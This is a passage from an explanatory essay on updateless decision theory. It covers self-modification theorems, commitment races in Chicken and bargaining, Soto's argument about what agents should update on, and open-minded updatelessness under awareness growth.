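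Their second theorem rules out cases like this by assuming that whenever a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each act in it also looks at least as good when the agent considers that act separately. Together with policy fairness, this implies that UDT1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself. They admit that the result depends almost entirely on the first assumption, since the agent trusts itself because it is assumed to believe its decisions are good.

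The third theorem requires the agent to reason about its later choice, and it needs five assumptions:

- A self-modification changes the response to exactly one other observation and can't force further modifications.
- Forcing a later act is worth the same as performing the harmless double when the later self would choose that act anyway.
- The agent expects to do at least as well by leaving the later act to a calculation of the best pair of acts as it would by naming the best pair itself.
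- The later self, choosing by its own rule, will pick its half of that best pair.
- The agent knows that its later self uses UDT1.0, though it needn't know which act this will produce.

In the proof, the second assumption implies that the value of forcing an act equals the value of a pair of acts that includes no self-modification in the present. This can't exceed the value of the best such pair, and the last three assumptions imply that the agent expects to get at least that much by leaving its later self alone. An appendix gives an earlier variant with a simpler coordination assumption, that if the agent learned one of its acts, this would never change its view of which other act is best.

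Demski and colleagues call the restriction on self-modification severe. The third assumption requires the agent to know how good its later choice will be before it knows what the choice is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

### Alice, Bob and their successors

There is a counterexample to the assumption about forced acts that predates the theorems. Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* considers agents that follow evidential decision theory (EDT), and so treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. Alice and Bob each choose a successor, and the successors then play a game in which either can pay $1 to send the other side $10. Each parent can deploy a "defect-bot", which never pays, or an updateless evidential agent that uses its parent's prior and utility function. Alice thinks Bob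 is equally likely to choose either one. She is almost certain that if both deploy updateless agents, those agents will act alike. But she believes that her choice of successor is no evidence about Bob's choice or about what any successor will do.

If Alice deploys the updateless agent, it will pay the $1. It sees its own payment as strong evidence that an updateless agent on Bob's side will pay too, so it calculates that paying is worth −1 + ½ × 10 = $4 and not paying is worth nothing. But Alice expects about $5 from Bob's side whatever she deploys. She therefore deploys the defect-bot, which is worth $5 to her, over the updateless agent, which is worth $4.

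Finnveden concludes that an evidential agent would want its successor to help those whose choices are correlated with the agent's own, and not those whose choices are correlated only with the successor's. Commenting on Demski's 2024 essay, he argued that the same applies to an agent that is already updateless. Its later decision is distinct from its present one, and may be correlated with facts that the present one isn't. The earlier self would not want the later self to spend money on the basis of those correlations. He therefore thought that UDT probably doesn't always avoid self-modification.

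Demski said he hadn't fully analysed the argument, but replied that results about self-modification always depend on assumptions, so we should ask when an agent would leave itself alone, not whether it always would. One could exclude the example by assuming that an act has the same correlations as an earlier self-modification that forces it. He admitted this was a big assumption, but he expected to need one of that kind. Choosing now to act a certain way later differs from making the same choice later only in the agent's way of thinking, not in its policy.

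Finnveden agreed that the assumption would probably defeat his example, but he wouldn't want to rely on it in practice. Suppose a person decides whether to program an early AI system to do something, and a thousand years later the resulting superintelligence makes the same decision using a computer the size of Jupiter. He would expect the person's decision to correlate mostly with the decisions of other humans and other evolved species, and the superintelligence's decision to correlate mostly with those of other superintelligences.

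The 2025 theorems don't settle this, because their fairness assumptions exclude the example. Alice and her successor can be treated as one agent at two times. By Alice's prior, forcing the later self to keep its dollar is worth $5. If the later self instead chooses to keep the dollar, this is evidence that an updateless agent on Bob's side does the same, so the value is about $0. Policy fairness would require the two values to be equal.

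Finnveden's example does not undermine the argument about the mugging, because the example assumes that nobody observes or predicts anyone else's choice, whereas Omega predicts the agent whether or not it rewrites itself. Finnveden notes that if Alice and Bob could each see what the other had deployed, an updateless successor would be much better than a defect-bot.

Demski regards such theorems as checks that a theory behaves sensibly in easy cases. He would count it as a success if, in harder cases, an updateless agent replaced itself with a reasonable successor. He also thinks it quite plausible that UDT needs to be generalised.

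### Binding oneself out of ignorance

Fairness can also fail if the agent has a broad prior. In a dialogue in Demski's 2024 essay, the defender of UDT argues that any departure from updatelessness gives an agent an incentive to rewrite itself. Demski answers that an agent with a broad prior is so ignorant that it will probably rewrite itself anyway, for bad reasons.

Suppose a robot can permanently disconnect its camera, which would cost it $5 in ordinary worlds. Its prior gives a 1 per cent chance to a world whose inhabitants pay $1,000 to any robot with a disconnected camera and can't be fooled by pretence. Disconnecting the camera has an expected value of 0.01 × 1,000 − 0.99 × 5 = $5.05, so the robot does it. An updateful robot that had first spent a day looking around and learned that no such inhabitants exist would have kept its camera. The risk of giving up the camera for nothing is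 greatest at the start, when the robot knows least, yet according to the rewriting argument an agent should bind itself as early as it can.

The problem is worse for agents that are still working out the consequences of what they know. Demski and colleagues discuss logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Its earliest probabilities can be almost anything, because the agent hasn't had time to think. They question whether an agent should do whatever it would have committed to at that stage.

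Demski also points out that if he can see that UDT has trouble learning, a rational agent should be able to see it too. An updateful agent that has thought about Lizard World may want to commit to paying Omega without committing to everything that seems best given its present beliefs.

*Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* applies this to people who build machines. Designers already know a great deal about the world, and a machine that never updates on those facts will give things up here for the sake of universes its designers know are not their own. This is an objection to the usual argument that designers might as well build an agent not to update if it will want to stop updating as soon as it can. The essay makes an exception for an updateless machine whose prior is close enough to its designers' beliefs, but doubts that a fully specified objective prior exists for them to agree on. It also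 predicts that a machine free to edit its code before it understands what it is doing will usually damage itself, and considers it reasonable to deny a machine that ability at first.

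## The 2023 and 2024 case that updatelessness leaves most problems open

By September 2023, Wei Dai had mostly stopped working on decision theory and was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), he suggested that its supporters had presented it badly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had promoted its own variant, functional decision theory, as a clear advance. Dai thought academic philosophers might have taken more interest if the institute had told them that this line of thinking made decision theory harder, since it left several major open questions where Newcomb's problem had been the only one. He later withdrew some of the criticism because he hadn't objected when the institute sent him drafts. UDT had looked like a clear advance early on, when it seemed to solve several problems at once and nobody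 knew how long the others would stay open.

He listed seven problems, and wasn't certain the list was complete:

- People seem to care specially about themselves and about their own place in the world. An agent with such values would want to change them. UDT avoids the issue by assuming that the agent has no such values.
- Agents can race to commit themselves even when they only reason about each other and never meet, and it isn't clear how to make an agent updateless about mathematics.
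- UDT treats rival views about how to reason from one's own existence and location as differences in preference. Dai doubted that this was right, and asked where the preferences would come from.
- A few causal decision theorists can do better than the many UDT agents around them.
- Game theory is more confusing for UDT agents than for causal ones.
- UDT assumes that an agent can read its own source code. People can't, so they need some other way to judge whether their decisions correlate with other people's.
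- Nobody has settled how to define what would follow if an algorithm gave a particular output, or whether any definition leads to reasonable decisions.

As far as Dai knew, none of these problems had a definitive solution, and most were "wide open". Vanessa Kosoy, who was developing her own theory of learning agents, objected to that phrase, but Dai kept his description. She thought the problems reduced to two questions in her research programme, and that progress there supported the intuition behind UDT.

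Sleeping Beauty illustrates the point about preferences. She wakes once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she never remembers an earlier waking. Each time she wakes, she can pay c dollars for a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. If she cares about her total winnings, a policy of always buying is worth

½(−c) + ½ · 2(1 − c) = 1 − 1.5c,

so she buys whenever the price is below 67 cents. If she cares about her average winnings per waking, the policy is worth ½ − c and she stops buying at 50 cents. Philosophers who argue about whether her probability of tails should be two thirds or one half would see two different beliefs in those prices. Under UDT she has the same prior both times, and only her preferences differ. Dai knew of no good reason to think this was wrong, but he observed that it turns a puzzle about belief into one about ethics, where the record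 of solving problems is poor.

The causal minority case is an exception to the rewriting argument. Suppose three agents meet in random pairs for a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get $3 each, and two defectors get $1 each. If a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets $5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Two of the agents follow UDT and reason alike, while the third is a causal decision theorist who always defects, and nobody can tell them apart. A UDT agent has an even chance of meeting the other one. If both cooperate, they expect $1.50 each, and if both defect, they get $1 each, so they cooperate. The causal agent always meets a cooperator and gets $5, but it would get only $3 if it rewrote itself to follow UDT.

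One commenter didn't think this was a serious problem for UDT, arguing that it is always an advantage if others believe that their choices are linked to yours and you know that they aren't. Dai replied with the reverse case, in which a single UDT agent among two causal agents gets $1 like everyone else. The advantage therefore goes only one way, and a causal agent doesn't always have reason to become more like a UDT agent. The problem is a real gap in the case for UDT, but it comes from cooperation between similar reasoners and would arise even if none of them ever observed anything. Of the seven problems, commitment races bear most directly on learning.

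### Racing to commit

Kokotajlo (2019) described the problem in general terms in *The Commitment Races problem* and credited others with working on it since 2009. It concerns agents that look only at the expected consequences of their options and ignore how those options arose. Such agents will threaten anyone likely to give in, and will give in to any credible threat unless they have a reputation to protect. Among them, whoever commits first can largely control what the others do.

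In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each can yield or dare. The table gives the result for one driver.

| | Other driver yields | Other driver dares |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | −0.5 | −1 |
| Dare | 0 | −10 |

Suppose that either driver can bind itself to dare by throwing its steering wheel out of the window in full view. A driver that waits will yield if it sees the other's wheel go, and if neither has thrown out the wheel, both yield. Let p be the probability that the other driver binds itself before seeing what this one does. Then

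binding is worth −10p,

waiting is worth −p − 0.5(1 − p) = −0.5 − 0.5p.

Binding is better whenever p is below 1/19, or about 5.3 per cent. If each driver puts p at 2 per cent, each expects to lose 0.2 by binding and 0.51 by waiting, so both throw out their wheels and lose 10 each.

It is generous to assume that two waiting drivers both yield, since each would rather dare against a yielder. If they choose without seeing each other, the stable solution is for each to dare with probability 1/19, with an average loss of about 0.53. That raises the threshold for binding only to 10/181, or 5.5 per cent.

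Both drivers in the crash calculated correctly from their priors, but each gave a 2 per cent probability to the other binding itself, which the other was certain to do for the same reason. A driver that realised this would treat its own choice as a guide to the other's and wait, because it would then lose 10 by binding and only 0.5 by waiting. But to realise this, the driver has to think about the other driver, which is risky because it will yield if it works out that the other has bound itself. The other may foresee this and bind itself for that reason.

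This is why Kokotajlo says that "first" doesn't refer to clock time. Each agent learns about the other through its own reasoning, and the order depends on which commitments it knows about when it chooses. An agent that commits at noon can still win against one that has been thinking since dawn, if the one that started earlier works out what the other will do before making its own choice. Two agents can race in this way even if they can never communicate.

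Some readers expected intelligent agents to see the crash coming and choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo replied that agents have to balance thinking more against committing sooner, and that racing pushes them to commit earlier than they otherwise would, perhaps before they are wise enough to choose well. As a group they would gain from learning more about each other, but each agent gains by committing a little earlier. He imagined two artificial agents that think for a while about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. These two standard formulas for dividing a gain can disagree, and when the agents meet years later, they go to war.

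He thought the stakes were very high but wasn't certain that races were a big problem. He also said that when he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and that he was glad he hadn't been able to commit himself to anything then.

The agents in his account start out updateful. They race to become updateless because that amounts to making many commitments at once, and each wants to make them before the others do. This is the rewriting argument applied to two agents at the same time. When a single agent faces Omega, the only drawback of binding itself early is the ignorance it starts from, but when two agents face each other, their early commitments can also conflict.

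A commenter pointed out that the philosopher Derek Parfit had described a similar contest in 1984. He imagined people who can't deceive one another and who never knowingly harm their own interests, except that some of them always carry out their threats. Such a person could enslave everyone else, unless the others became known for ignoring threats. In Parfit's story, a slave on a desert island does this. His master, who has a bomb that would destroy them both, forgets that the slave has changed and threatens to set it off over a coconut. The slave refuses, knowing what will happen, and they both die. Parfit thought it was rational for the slave to acquire this disposition but irrational to act on it. An updateless agent would consider the refusal rational too. A disposition to ignore threats only protects people from threateners who take it into account.

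### Soto's argument

In 2017 Demski published a post titled *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. Soto's essay of February 2024 reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He had often heard people dismiss problems about conflict or cooperation by saying that superintelligences, machines far more capable than people, would simply be updateless. He answered that nobody knows a satisfactory way to be updateless, that superintelligences wouldn't automatically adopt one, and that bargaining between them might not improve much if they did.

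Soto begins with the two ways a fact can affect an agent. The agent can use the fact to choose better, and others can exploit how its choice depends on the fact. Soto illustrates this with Chicken. Suppose a driver reads the other's move, then yields if the other dares and dares if the other yields. A fraction s of the drivers it might meet are stubborn and dare whatever happens, while the rest are readers, who work out its policy and choose the best response.

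| Policy | Against a stubborn driver | Against a reader | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to the other's move | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Dare whatever the other does | −10 | 0 | −10s |

Responding to the other driver's move saves the agent 9 points against a stubborn driver. It loses the agent a point against a reader, who sees that the agent will give way and dares. Responding is therefore better only if s, the probability that the other driver is stubborn, is above 10 per cent. A driver that puts s at 15 per cent will respond, but two drivers that both put it at 5 per cent will ignore each other's moves and crash.

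The same trade-off applies to facts that an agent works out rather than observes. Computing the trillionth digit of π might help an agent in many situations it can't foresee. But if Omega uses that digit in place of a coin, then once the agent has computed it, the agent will stop caring about what would happen if the digit were different. Soto thinks this trade-off arises for every mathematical fact, including those people learned long ago. In bargaining, an agent may regret even making a rough guess about what the other side will do or thinking briefly about its incentives.

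Soto objects to the obvious remedy of learning everything and then deciding which parts to use. If that decision depends on what the agent has learned, the agent is as exploitable as before. Otherwise, the agent made it under its prior and is simply being updateless.

Suppose a driver sees the other's steering wheel fly out of the window and then asks whether to use this knowledge. Ignoring it means losing 10 and using it means losing 1, so the driver uses it and yields. The other driver could foresee that decision. If our driver had decided beforehand to ignore steering wheels, it would have based that decision on its estimate of s. Likewise, in the counterfactual mugging, an agent that has seen tails and then considers whether to let tails affect its payment will conclude that it should.

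An updateless agent can use a fact for one purpose and ignore it for another, as Soto and Yudkowsky agreed in their exchange about learning. But Soto points out that agents usually can't list the situations they will face, how each fact would help in them, or even which facts they can learn. They must therefore make choices about whole classes of facts.

He concludes that what to update on is a free parameter, meaning that the theory doesn't determine it. The agent's prior does, and no single rule can determine it for every prior. There is also no single scale from updateful to updateless. One agent might let its actions depend on what it sees but not on what it calculates, while another might do the reverse, and neither would be more updateless than the other.

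Soto had worked on the problem with Demski, using logical induction, and says this only made the trade-off look more fundamental. He argues that functional decision theory doesn't remove it either, because somebody has to give the agent a prior about how its calculations affect other agents, and that prior may lead it to commit without further thought. Diffractor had unpublished results in which updateless policies aren't very hard to compute and eventually earn good payoffs. These results depend on the assumption that there isn't much information that would leave an agent worse off if it learned it. Daniel Herrmann wanted to give up talk of counterfactuals and update on everything. Others proposed revising the prior when new possibilities come up. Soto sees this as a way of choosing sensible partial commitments and doesn't think it removes the trade-off, although he acknowledges that others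 disagree.

The argument about deciding what to use is sound regardless of the numbers in the example. Any procedure for selecting information either responds to the information or doesn't, so no agent can have the full benefits of both learning and commitment in every possible environment. This doesn't show that the loss is large in any particular environment. With s at 0 or 1, the driver gives up nothing by choosing the better policy, and it can lose a great deal only if its estimate of s is wrong in the direction that leads to a crash.

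### Estimates about superintelligences

Soto attached rough numbers to his conclusion. He took "very likely" to mean a probability above 80 per cent, and he wrote that none of the following looked very likely:

- Most superintelligences will converge on the same neatly specified level of updatelessness.
- That level will be high.
- They will all be able to choose their policies from roughly the same state of ignorance, so that they can trade with every kind of intelligence, including humans, without any causal contact.
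- When they do interact causally, they will easily coordinate from the start on outcomes that no one could improve for one side without harming another, and will avoid commitment races.

He added that he would personally go further and call it unlikely, meaning below 50 per cent, but he didn't give a separate figure for each claim. In a later comment he said that successful coordination between superintelligences in causal contact might be one of the more probable items. These are one researcher's judgements, and he didn't derive them from a model. A probability below 50 per cent could still mean a substantial chance that the optimists are right.

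Soto responds to the view that a superintelligence will solve this as it solves other problems that defeat humans. Some tasks, such as beating a human at Go, have a fixed difficulty however capable the agent becomes, but beating a copy of yourself at Go gets harder as you improve. Soto thinks coordination is like playing a copy, because more capable agents get better both at cooperating and at taking a slightly larger share. He grants that the first ability might grow much faster than the second, but says this needs an argument. The Go analogy doesn't settle the matter, because two copies playing Go can't both win, while two drivers in Chicken both want to avoid a crash.

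He also suggested that updateful agents might survive longer, and compared them to gamblers who limit their stakes. A gambler who wins an even-money bet 60 per cent of the time maximises her expected wealth by staking everything on every bet. After ten bets her expected wealth is about six times what she started with, but she is broke unless she has won all ten, which has a 0.6 per cent chance of happening. A Kelly bettor chooses her stake to make her wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run. Here she stakes a fifth of her wealth each time, never goes broke, and typically grows about 2 per cent richer per bet. An updateless agent that commits itself to daring risks a great deal on its prior, while an updateful one can always respond to what it meets and avoid the crash.

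Soto immediately added a point on the other side, that others may exploit updateful agents until they have lost most of their resources. In Chicken, either kind of agent may last longer. Suppose that 2 per cent of opponents bind themselves, that a crash destroys the agent, and that each agent starts with 10 points. An agent that waits loses at least 0.5 points in every game, so it has nothing left after 20 games, while an agent that binds itself has a 67 per cent chance of surviving those games. If each game also brings in a point of income, the waiting agent never runs out, while the agent that binds itself has only a 13 per cent chance of lasting 100 games.

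The mix of agents would also change if those with higher average earnings multiplied faster. Drivers that bind themselves earn more on average than those that wait when fewer than one driver in 19 does so, and less when more do. The population could therefore settle with one driver in 19 binding itself and a crash in one meeting out of 361. Soto said it was unclear how selection would work out in AI training, among agents on Earth or between galaxies, and he thought a superintelligence's decision theory might depend on accidents of its history.

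### Refusing often enough to deter

Yudkowsky makes an exception for agents who accept a loss to punish others for learning. It doesn't cover the drivers who exploit an informed opponent in Chicken, because they gain half a point by doing so. But in a reply to Kokotajlo, he also addressed commitment races directly, saying he thinks they only happen between agents that respond foolishly to someone who claims to be committed.

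Yudkowsky supposes that two players can share $10 if they agree on a division and get nothing if they don't. One of them demands $6 and refuses to take less. Yudkowsky thinks $5 is fair, so he would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player can then expect slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5, and would have done better by asking for $5. Committing to the demand earlier doesn't help, since Yudkowsky's response doesn't depend on when it was made.

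One of Soto's readers proposed the same thing for Chicken, arguing that the updateless response to a driver who has thrown out the steering wheel is to keep going with just enough probability to make the other driver regret not having coordinated. In the game above, each driver loses 0.5 by coordinating. If our driver dares with probability x against a bound opponent, the opponent's average result is −10x, which is worse than −0.5 when x is above 5 per cent. At 5 per cent, our driver loses 1.45 on average to a bound opponent, compared with 1 if it always yielded. This small extra loss, which occurs only against bound drivers, removes the reason for binding.

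This works only on drivers who consider the policy before binding themselves. Those who have already bound themselves will cause a crash in one meeting out of 20. Both sides must also agree about what counts as coordinating. Chicken is symmetrical, so an even split is the natural standard. Other disputes have no such standard, and each side may sincerely think a different division is fair. If one player believes she deserves $6 of the $10 and refuses to take less, while the other thinks they deserve $5 each and gives in five times out of six, she averages $5 and the other averages $3.33. Failed deals lose them an average of $1.67 between them, which is much less than they would lose in a war.

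Soto replied to Yudkowsky that a third kind of player could apply the same method to the standard itself. It could punish its opponent in proportion to how far the amount the opponent thinks fair is from its own standard, until the opponent did better by adopting that standard. Yudkowsky didn't expect capable agents to compete over who could reason at the higher level. He would refuse anything below $9 from an opponent who did, however sophisticated the opponent became. Soto agreed that a superintelligence could carry out this policy, but saw no reason to expect that most would. Someone who refuses a bad deal also loses whatever it offered, and an agent that believes most others will adjust to it has a reason to be stubborn.

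Kokotajlo largely agreed with Yudkowsky about how rational agents would behave, and said his worry was about the agents that people will actually build. Dai was less sure that a good solution exists even in theory. He had thought about the problem on and off since 2009, and he didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's reasoning about one game into a general decision theory, even informally. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic structural issue he didn't know how to resolve, and said he had only been describing properties a solution should have. So their disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Yudkowsky is confident that agents can do better than racing, but nobody in the exchange offers a general theory of how to do it.

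Another of Soto's readers believed that updatelessness would prevent races. The reader argued that races happen when agents treat accurate information about each other as dangerous, and that information can never hurt an updateless agent because it can always do what it would have done without it. Soto agreed that such an agent doesn't fear information, but said it can still choose badly when it decides under its prior how to use that information. In the crash between two drivers who each put s at 5 per cent, neither was afraid to look, but each had concluded that what it saw shouldn't change what it did. A procedure that no information can harm, whatever the prior, has to be completely updateless, which Soto thinks is undesirable for other reasons. He did think agents with favourable priors would coordinate, and the reader came to see the problem as finding a method that works across priors.

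### Hiding from prediction

Commitment only helps an agent if others can predict what it would do, so some commenters looked for ways to prevent prediction. One pointed out that agents can use quantum randomness, which no opponent can foresee, or make a choice depend on obscure details of their own past. An agent could also follow one random path through a calculation so complicated that others would have to run every path to learn the overall odds.

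For the counterfactual mugging, the commenter imagined an agent that intends to pay but secretly keeps some chance of not paying. In Soto's version, the prize is $1,000 and an agent that always pays expects to gain $450. An agent that could make Omega expect payment and then never pay would expect $500, so hiding its intentions could earn it at most $50 more. The attempt also becomes a contest between the agent and Omega over which can simulate the other with less computation.

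Randomness alone doesn't help the agent much. If Omega pays in proportion to the agent's chance of paying, Omega needs to know only that chance, and a quantum coin with known odds doesn't hide it. To hide the odds as well, the agent has to be hard to simulate. The drawback is that an agent nobody can predict can't profit from anyone's trust. Omega pays it nothing on heads, and it can't frighten another driver by committing itself in secret.

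In Chicken, being unable to see the other driver might help. One of Kokotajlo's readers suggested that a driver could counter the trick of throwing out the steering wheel by wearing a blindfold. If both drivers wear one, neither has a reason to throw out the wheel. They again choose without seeing each other, and if both follow the stable solution of daring one time in 19, they crash about once in 361 games. Kokotajlo objected that the drivers must then decide whether to wear a blindfold, which again depends on what each expects of the other. If both expect the other to be looking, both may commit to daring, blindfolded or not.

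*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) started from the same idea. An agent was supposed to be able to resist influence easily by not simulating the other agent until it had made its own commitment. Within four days of posting, its author had found a potentially fatal flaw in that argument. The more modest claim that remained was that if both sides race and their commitments overlap only a little, the method can stop the overlap from escalating into disaster. Yudkowsky's calculation has the same limit. It keeps the losses from small disagreements about fairness small, but it can't guarantee that the disagreements will be small.

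### Which problems remain solved

None of this affects the counterfactual mugging as Nesov told it. The story fixes Omega's rule for paying, so Omega doesn't change it on learning the agent's policy, and the agent can't gain anything by acting first. There is no competing agent whose beliefs could upset the calculation. The transparent-box problem is similar, and so is Alice's card game, as long as Bob reasons as described. An updateless agent still needs a suitable prior in these cases, which is a difficulty in its own right, but commitment races don't add to it.

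The usual answer to the blackmail problem, refusing to pay, is less secure. The automated trader can safely refuse only because the researcher responds to its policy. Suppose instead that a fraction s of researchers have bound themselves to release the virus whatever the trader's policy, and that the virus costs the trader $150 million. Refusing then costs s × $150 million on average, while paying costs $100 million every time. Refusing is still better if s is below two thirds, but this no longer follows from the structure of the problem. It depends on a belief about who committed first.

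Soto's argument against updatelessness is strongest for bargaining between agents that can all predict one another. Updateful agents have no solution to such games either, so either choice leads to losses. In the first table, an updateful driver that waits loses half a point against every other waiting driver and a full point against every driver that has bound itself. The more of its opponents know this, the more of them will bind themselves.

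A commenter on Soto's essay concluded that updatelessness wasn't the real problem. The commenter thought that people want a decision theory that reduces many-player games to single-player problems, and that this is possible only in very simple situations. Soto agreed that the obstacle is strategic interaction, at least as people currently model it. He added that practical remedies suited to our actual situation could greatly reduce the problem, perhaps almost eliminate it, though he wasn't sure he was that optimistic.

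## Revising the prior when new possibilities come into view

An agent that has never thought of stubborn opponents has no probability for them, whereas a driver who thinks that 5 per cent of her opponents are stubborn has one that may be wrong. Conditioning on evidence won't supply the missing probability, because it never gives any to a possibility that started with none. Philosophers call it awareness growth when an agent conceives of a possibility that its prior did not contain. The agent then needs something besides Bayes' rule to give that possibility a probability. An updateless agent also has to decide what to do about its policy, which it chose without considering the new possibility.

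Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) took up this problem in *Open-minded updatelessness*, with early AI systems in mind. An agent in a commitment race may bind itself before it has thought of everything that matters. For example, an AI system might commit to a hard bargaining position before it has conceived of the other side's ideas about fairness.

### Closed and open minds

An updateless agent may think of a new possibility after it has fixed its prior and chosen its policy. If it is closed-mindedly updateless, it ignores the possibility and keeps to its policy. If it is open-mindedly updateless, it asks which prior it should have held from the point of view at which it decided to stop updating, given everything it can now conceive of, and follows the policy that is best under that prior. It needn't imagine a mind that knows nothing. LessWrong's topic page now uses "open-minded updatelessness"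 more loosely, for approaches that allow some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence.

Suppose an agent in the counterfactual mugging has considered both sides of the coin but has never thought of impostors. Seeing tails gives it no new possibility to consider, so it pays whether it is open-minded or closed-minded. Then it thinks of the swindler described earlier, who only pretends to be Omega. If it decides that it should have given swindlers a prior probability of 99 per cent, paying has an expected value of −$49.50. If it decides on 50 per cent, the expected value is $2,425.

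| Agent | Has only seen tails | Now gives swindlers 50% | Now gives swindlers 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updateful | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Closed-mindedly updateless | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Open-mindedly updateless | Pays | Pays | Refuses |

In the last column, the open-minded agent refuses, as an updateful agent would, but for a different reason. It now thinks the person asking is hardly ever the real Omega, though it still gives heads and tails equal weight in the worlds where the real Omega is asking.

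A closed-minded agent is dynamically consistent because nothing it thinks of later can make it drop its plan. Macé and colleagues still consider closed-mindedness clearly undesirable if the prior leaves out something important. Closed-mindedness can also leave the agent without instructions. Suppose a player commits to a move in a board game and then discovers a rule that forbids it. The player could become open-minded in such cases, or make the legal move closest to the planned one, but either response requires adding something to the original commitment.

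### Alice and the predictor

Their main example is a game of Chicken in which Alice faces a predictor who moves first. She sees his move, but he has already predicted her policy. She gets 0 if she dares and he yields, −1 if she yields and he dares, and −10 if they crash. A normal predictor chooses his best reply to her policy, so he dares if she would yield to a dare and yields if she would dare back. A predictor whom Macé and colleagues call crazy dares whatever her policy is. Let p be the prior probability that he is crazy. Alice should dare if she sees him yield, so she only has to decide how to respond to a dare.

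As with the stubborn drivers described earlier, daring back is worth −10p and yielding is worth −1, so Alice does better by yielding if p is above 1/10. A predictor can be rational and still count as crazy. He may have dared by mistake, or because he wrongly predicted that Alice would yield. He may have bound himself to a principle of fairness that she has never heard of, or some process of selection may have given him a preference for crashing.

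Suppose that Alice has thought only of the normal type of opponent. Her policy is to dare back if he dares, and she is certain that he will yield. Instead he dares, and it occurs to her for the first time that a predictor might dare whatever she does. She might also have wondered whether she had misperceived his move, but Macé and colleagues leave that possibility out.

The model has to track what Alice has thought of as well as what she has seen. She can be in three situations: she sees the predictor yield, she sees him dare while knowing only of the normal type, or she sees him dare while knowing of both the normal and the crazy type. Her policy assigns an act to each situation, and a normal predictor foresees all three acts. If she would dare in every situation, he yields, and she never thinks of the crazy type.

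When the crazy type occurs to her, an open-minded Alice asks what probability she should have given it at the start. If she divides probability equally among the types she knows of, the answer is 1/2. Daring back is then worth −5 and yielding −1, so she yields. Macé and colleagues call equal division unrealistic here and suggest that she might instead consider what processes produce the opponents she could meet, and how common each kind would be.

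The open-minded Alice remains updateless throughout. The dare makes her think of a new type of predictor, but she doesn't use it as evidence about which type she is facing. Suppose she settles on p = 1/20 instead of 1/2. Daring back is then worth −0.5, so she dares back at a predictor who has already dared. Since a normal predictor would have foreseen this and yielded, she can infer that this one is crazy and that she is about to lose 10 points. She accepts the loss for the sake of the games in which a normal predictor yields to her, just as an updateless agent pays Omega on tails because of what it gains on heads. An updateful Alice would yield to a dare at any value of p.

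### How a normal predictor can exploit her

A normal predictor may foresee that if he dares, Alice will think of the crazy type, give it a probability of 1/2 and yield. He therefore dares, and Alice gets −1, although he would have yielded if she had been closed-minded.

Macé and colleagues call this weakness awareness-growth exploitability. An agent has it if, under some priors, there is a type of adversary whose best policy makes the agent aware of something new, and the policies that then look best to the agent do strictly worse against that adversary than the ones that looked best before. The agent evaluates both sets of policies with its enlarged awareness. Here the adversary is the normal predictor, and Alice gets −1 against him by yielding and 0 by daring back.

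Some readers thought revising the prior in this way brought back the problem updatelessness was supposed to solve. One of them imagined threatening an open-minded agent so that it would become aware of the threat and give in. Agents would then race to influence which possibilities others become aware of, as they had raced to influence what others know. The reader acknowledged that influencing awareness might be harder, because a threat the agent has already thought of doesn't change its prior.

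A defender correctly replied that an agent with the same prior that had known about crazy predictors from the start would also have wanted to yield. A fully informed Alice with p at 1/2 plans to yield too, so a normal predictor dares against her and she gets −1. She loses the point because of her prior, whether she thought of the crazy type early or late. The defender added that open-mindedness only gives others a reason to tell the agent things it would have wanted to know from the start.

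But an adversary can also choose what to leave out. Suppose there are nine other types that Alice has never considered, all of whom yield to anyone who would dare back. If she had thought of all eleven types and given them equal probability, the crazy type's probability would have been 1/11, which is below the threshold, and she would have dared back. Instead, the normal predictor's dare brings only the crazy type to mind, so she gives it probability 1/2 and yields. She would have wanted to know about the other nine types as well as the crazy one.

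### Best under the new prior, or safe from exploitation

Macé and colleagues distinguish two versions of open-mindedness, ex-ante optimal and unexploitable. When an ex-ante optimal agent's awareness grows, it adopts the prior it should have had at the outset, then follows the best policy under that prior among those that fit what it has already done. An unexploitable agent does the same unless revising its policy would make it exploitable, in which case it keeps to a policy it found acceptable before its awareness grew. When p is 1/2, the ex-ante optimal Alice yields to a dare, while the unexploitable Alice dares back.

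Alice can only dare or yield. If p is above 1/10, yielding is best under the revised prior, but it lets the normal predictor exploit her. Daring back protects her from him, but it is worth −10p, which is less than the −1 she gets by yielding. So no rule can always be both optimal and unexploitable. Optimality and unexploitability conflict whenever an adversary can make the agent change its mind, and the change leaves the agent worse off against that adversary but better off on average over everyone it might be facing. If p is below 1/10, they don't conflict, because Alice dares back under both versions.

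This argument considers only policies that fix each response for certain. Alice may also be able to randomise, like a player who refuses an unfair offer just often enough to deter it. Suppose the predictor's payoffs mirror hers, and she dares back slightly more than one time in ten, so that he can predict the odds but not the outcome. A normal predictor would lose slightly more than 1 on average by daring and exactly 1 by yielding, so he yields and Alice gets 0. Against a crazy predictor she averages about −1.9, so the policy is worth about −1.9p. At p = 1/2 that is −0.95, a little better than the −1 she gets by always yielding, and the normal predictor can't exploit it. If p is above 10/19, or about 53 per cent, always yielding is best and he can exploit her again, so randomising makes the conflict rarer but doesn't remove it.

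Macé and colleagues prefer the ex-ante optimal version and think the unexploitable one puts too much weight on avoiding exploitation. An unexploitable Alice crashes when she meets a crazy predictor, even though daring back was a bad policy by her own revised prior. To follow the best policy under that prior, she has to accept that she will sometimes lose a point to a normal predictor. How often this happens depends on how many crazy predictors there really are. If there are none, the open-minded Alice loses a point in every game, while the closed-minded one loses nothing.

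### What the new prior should be

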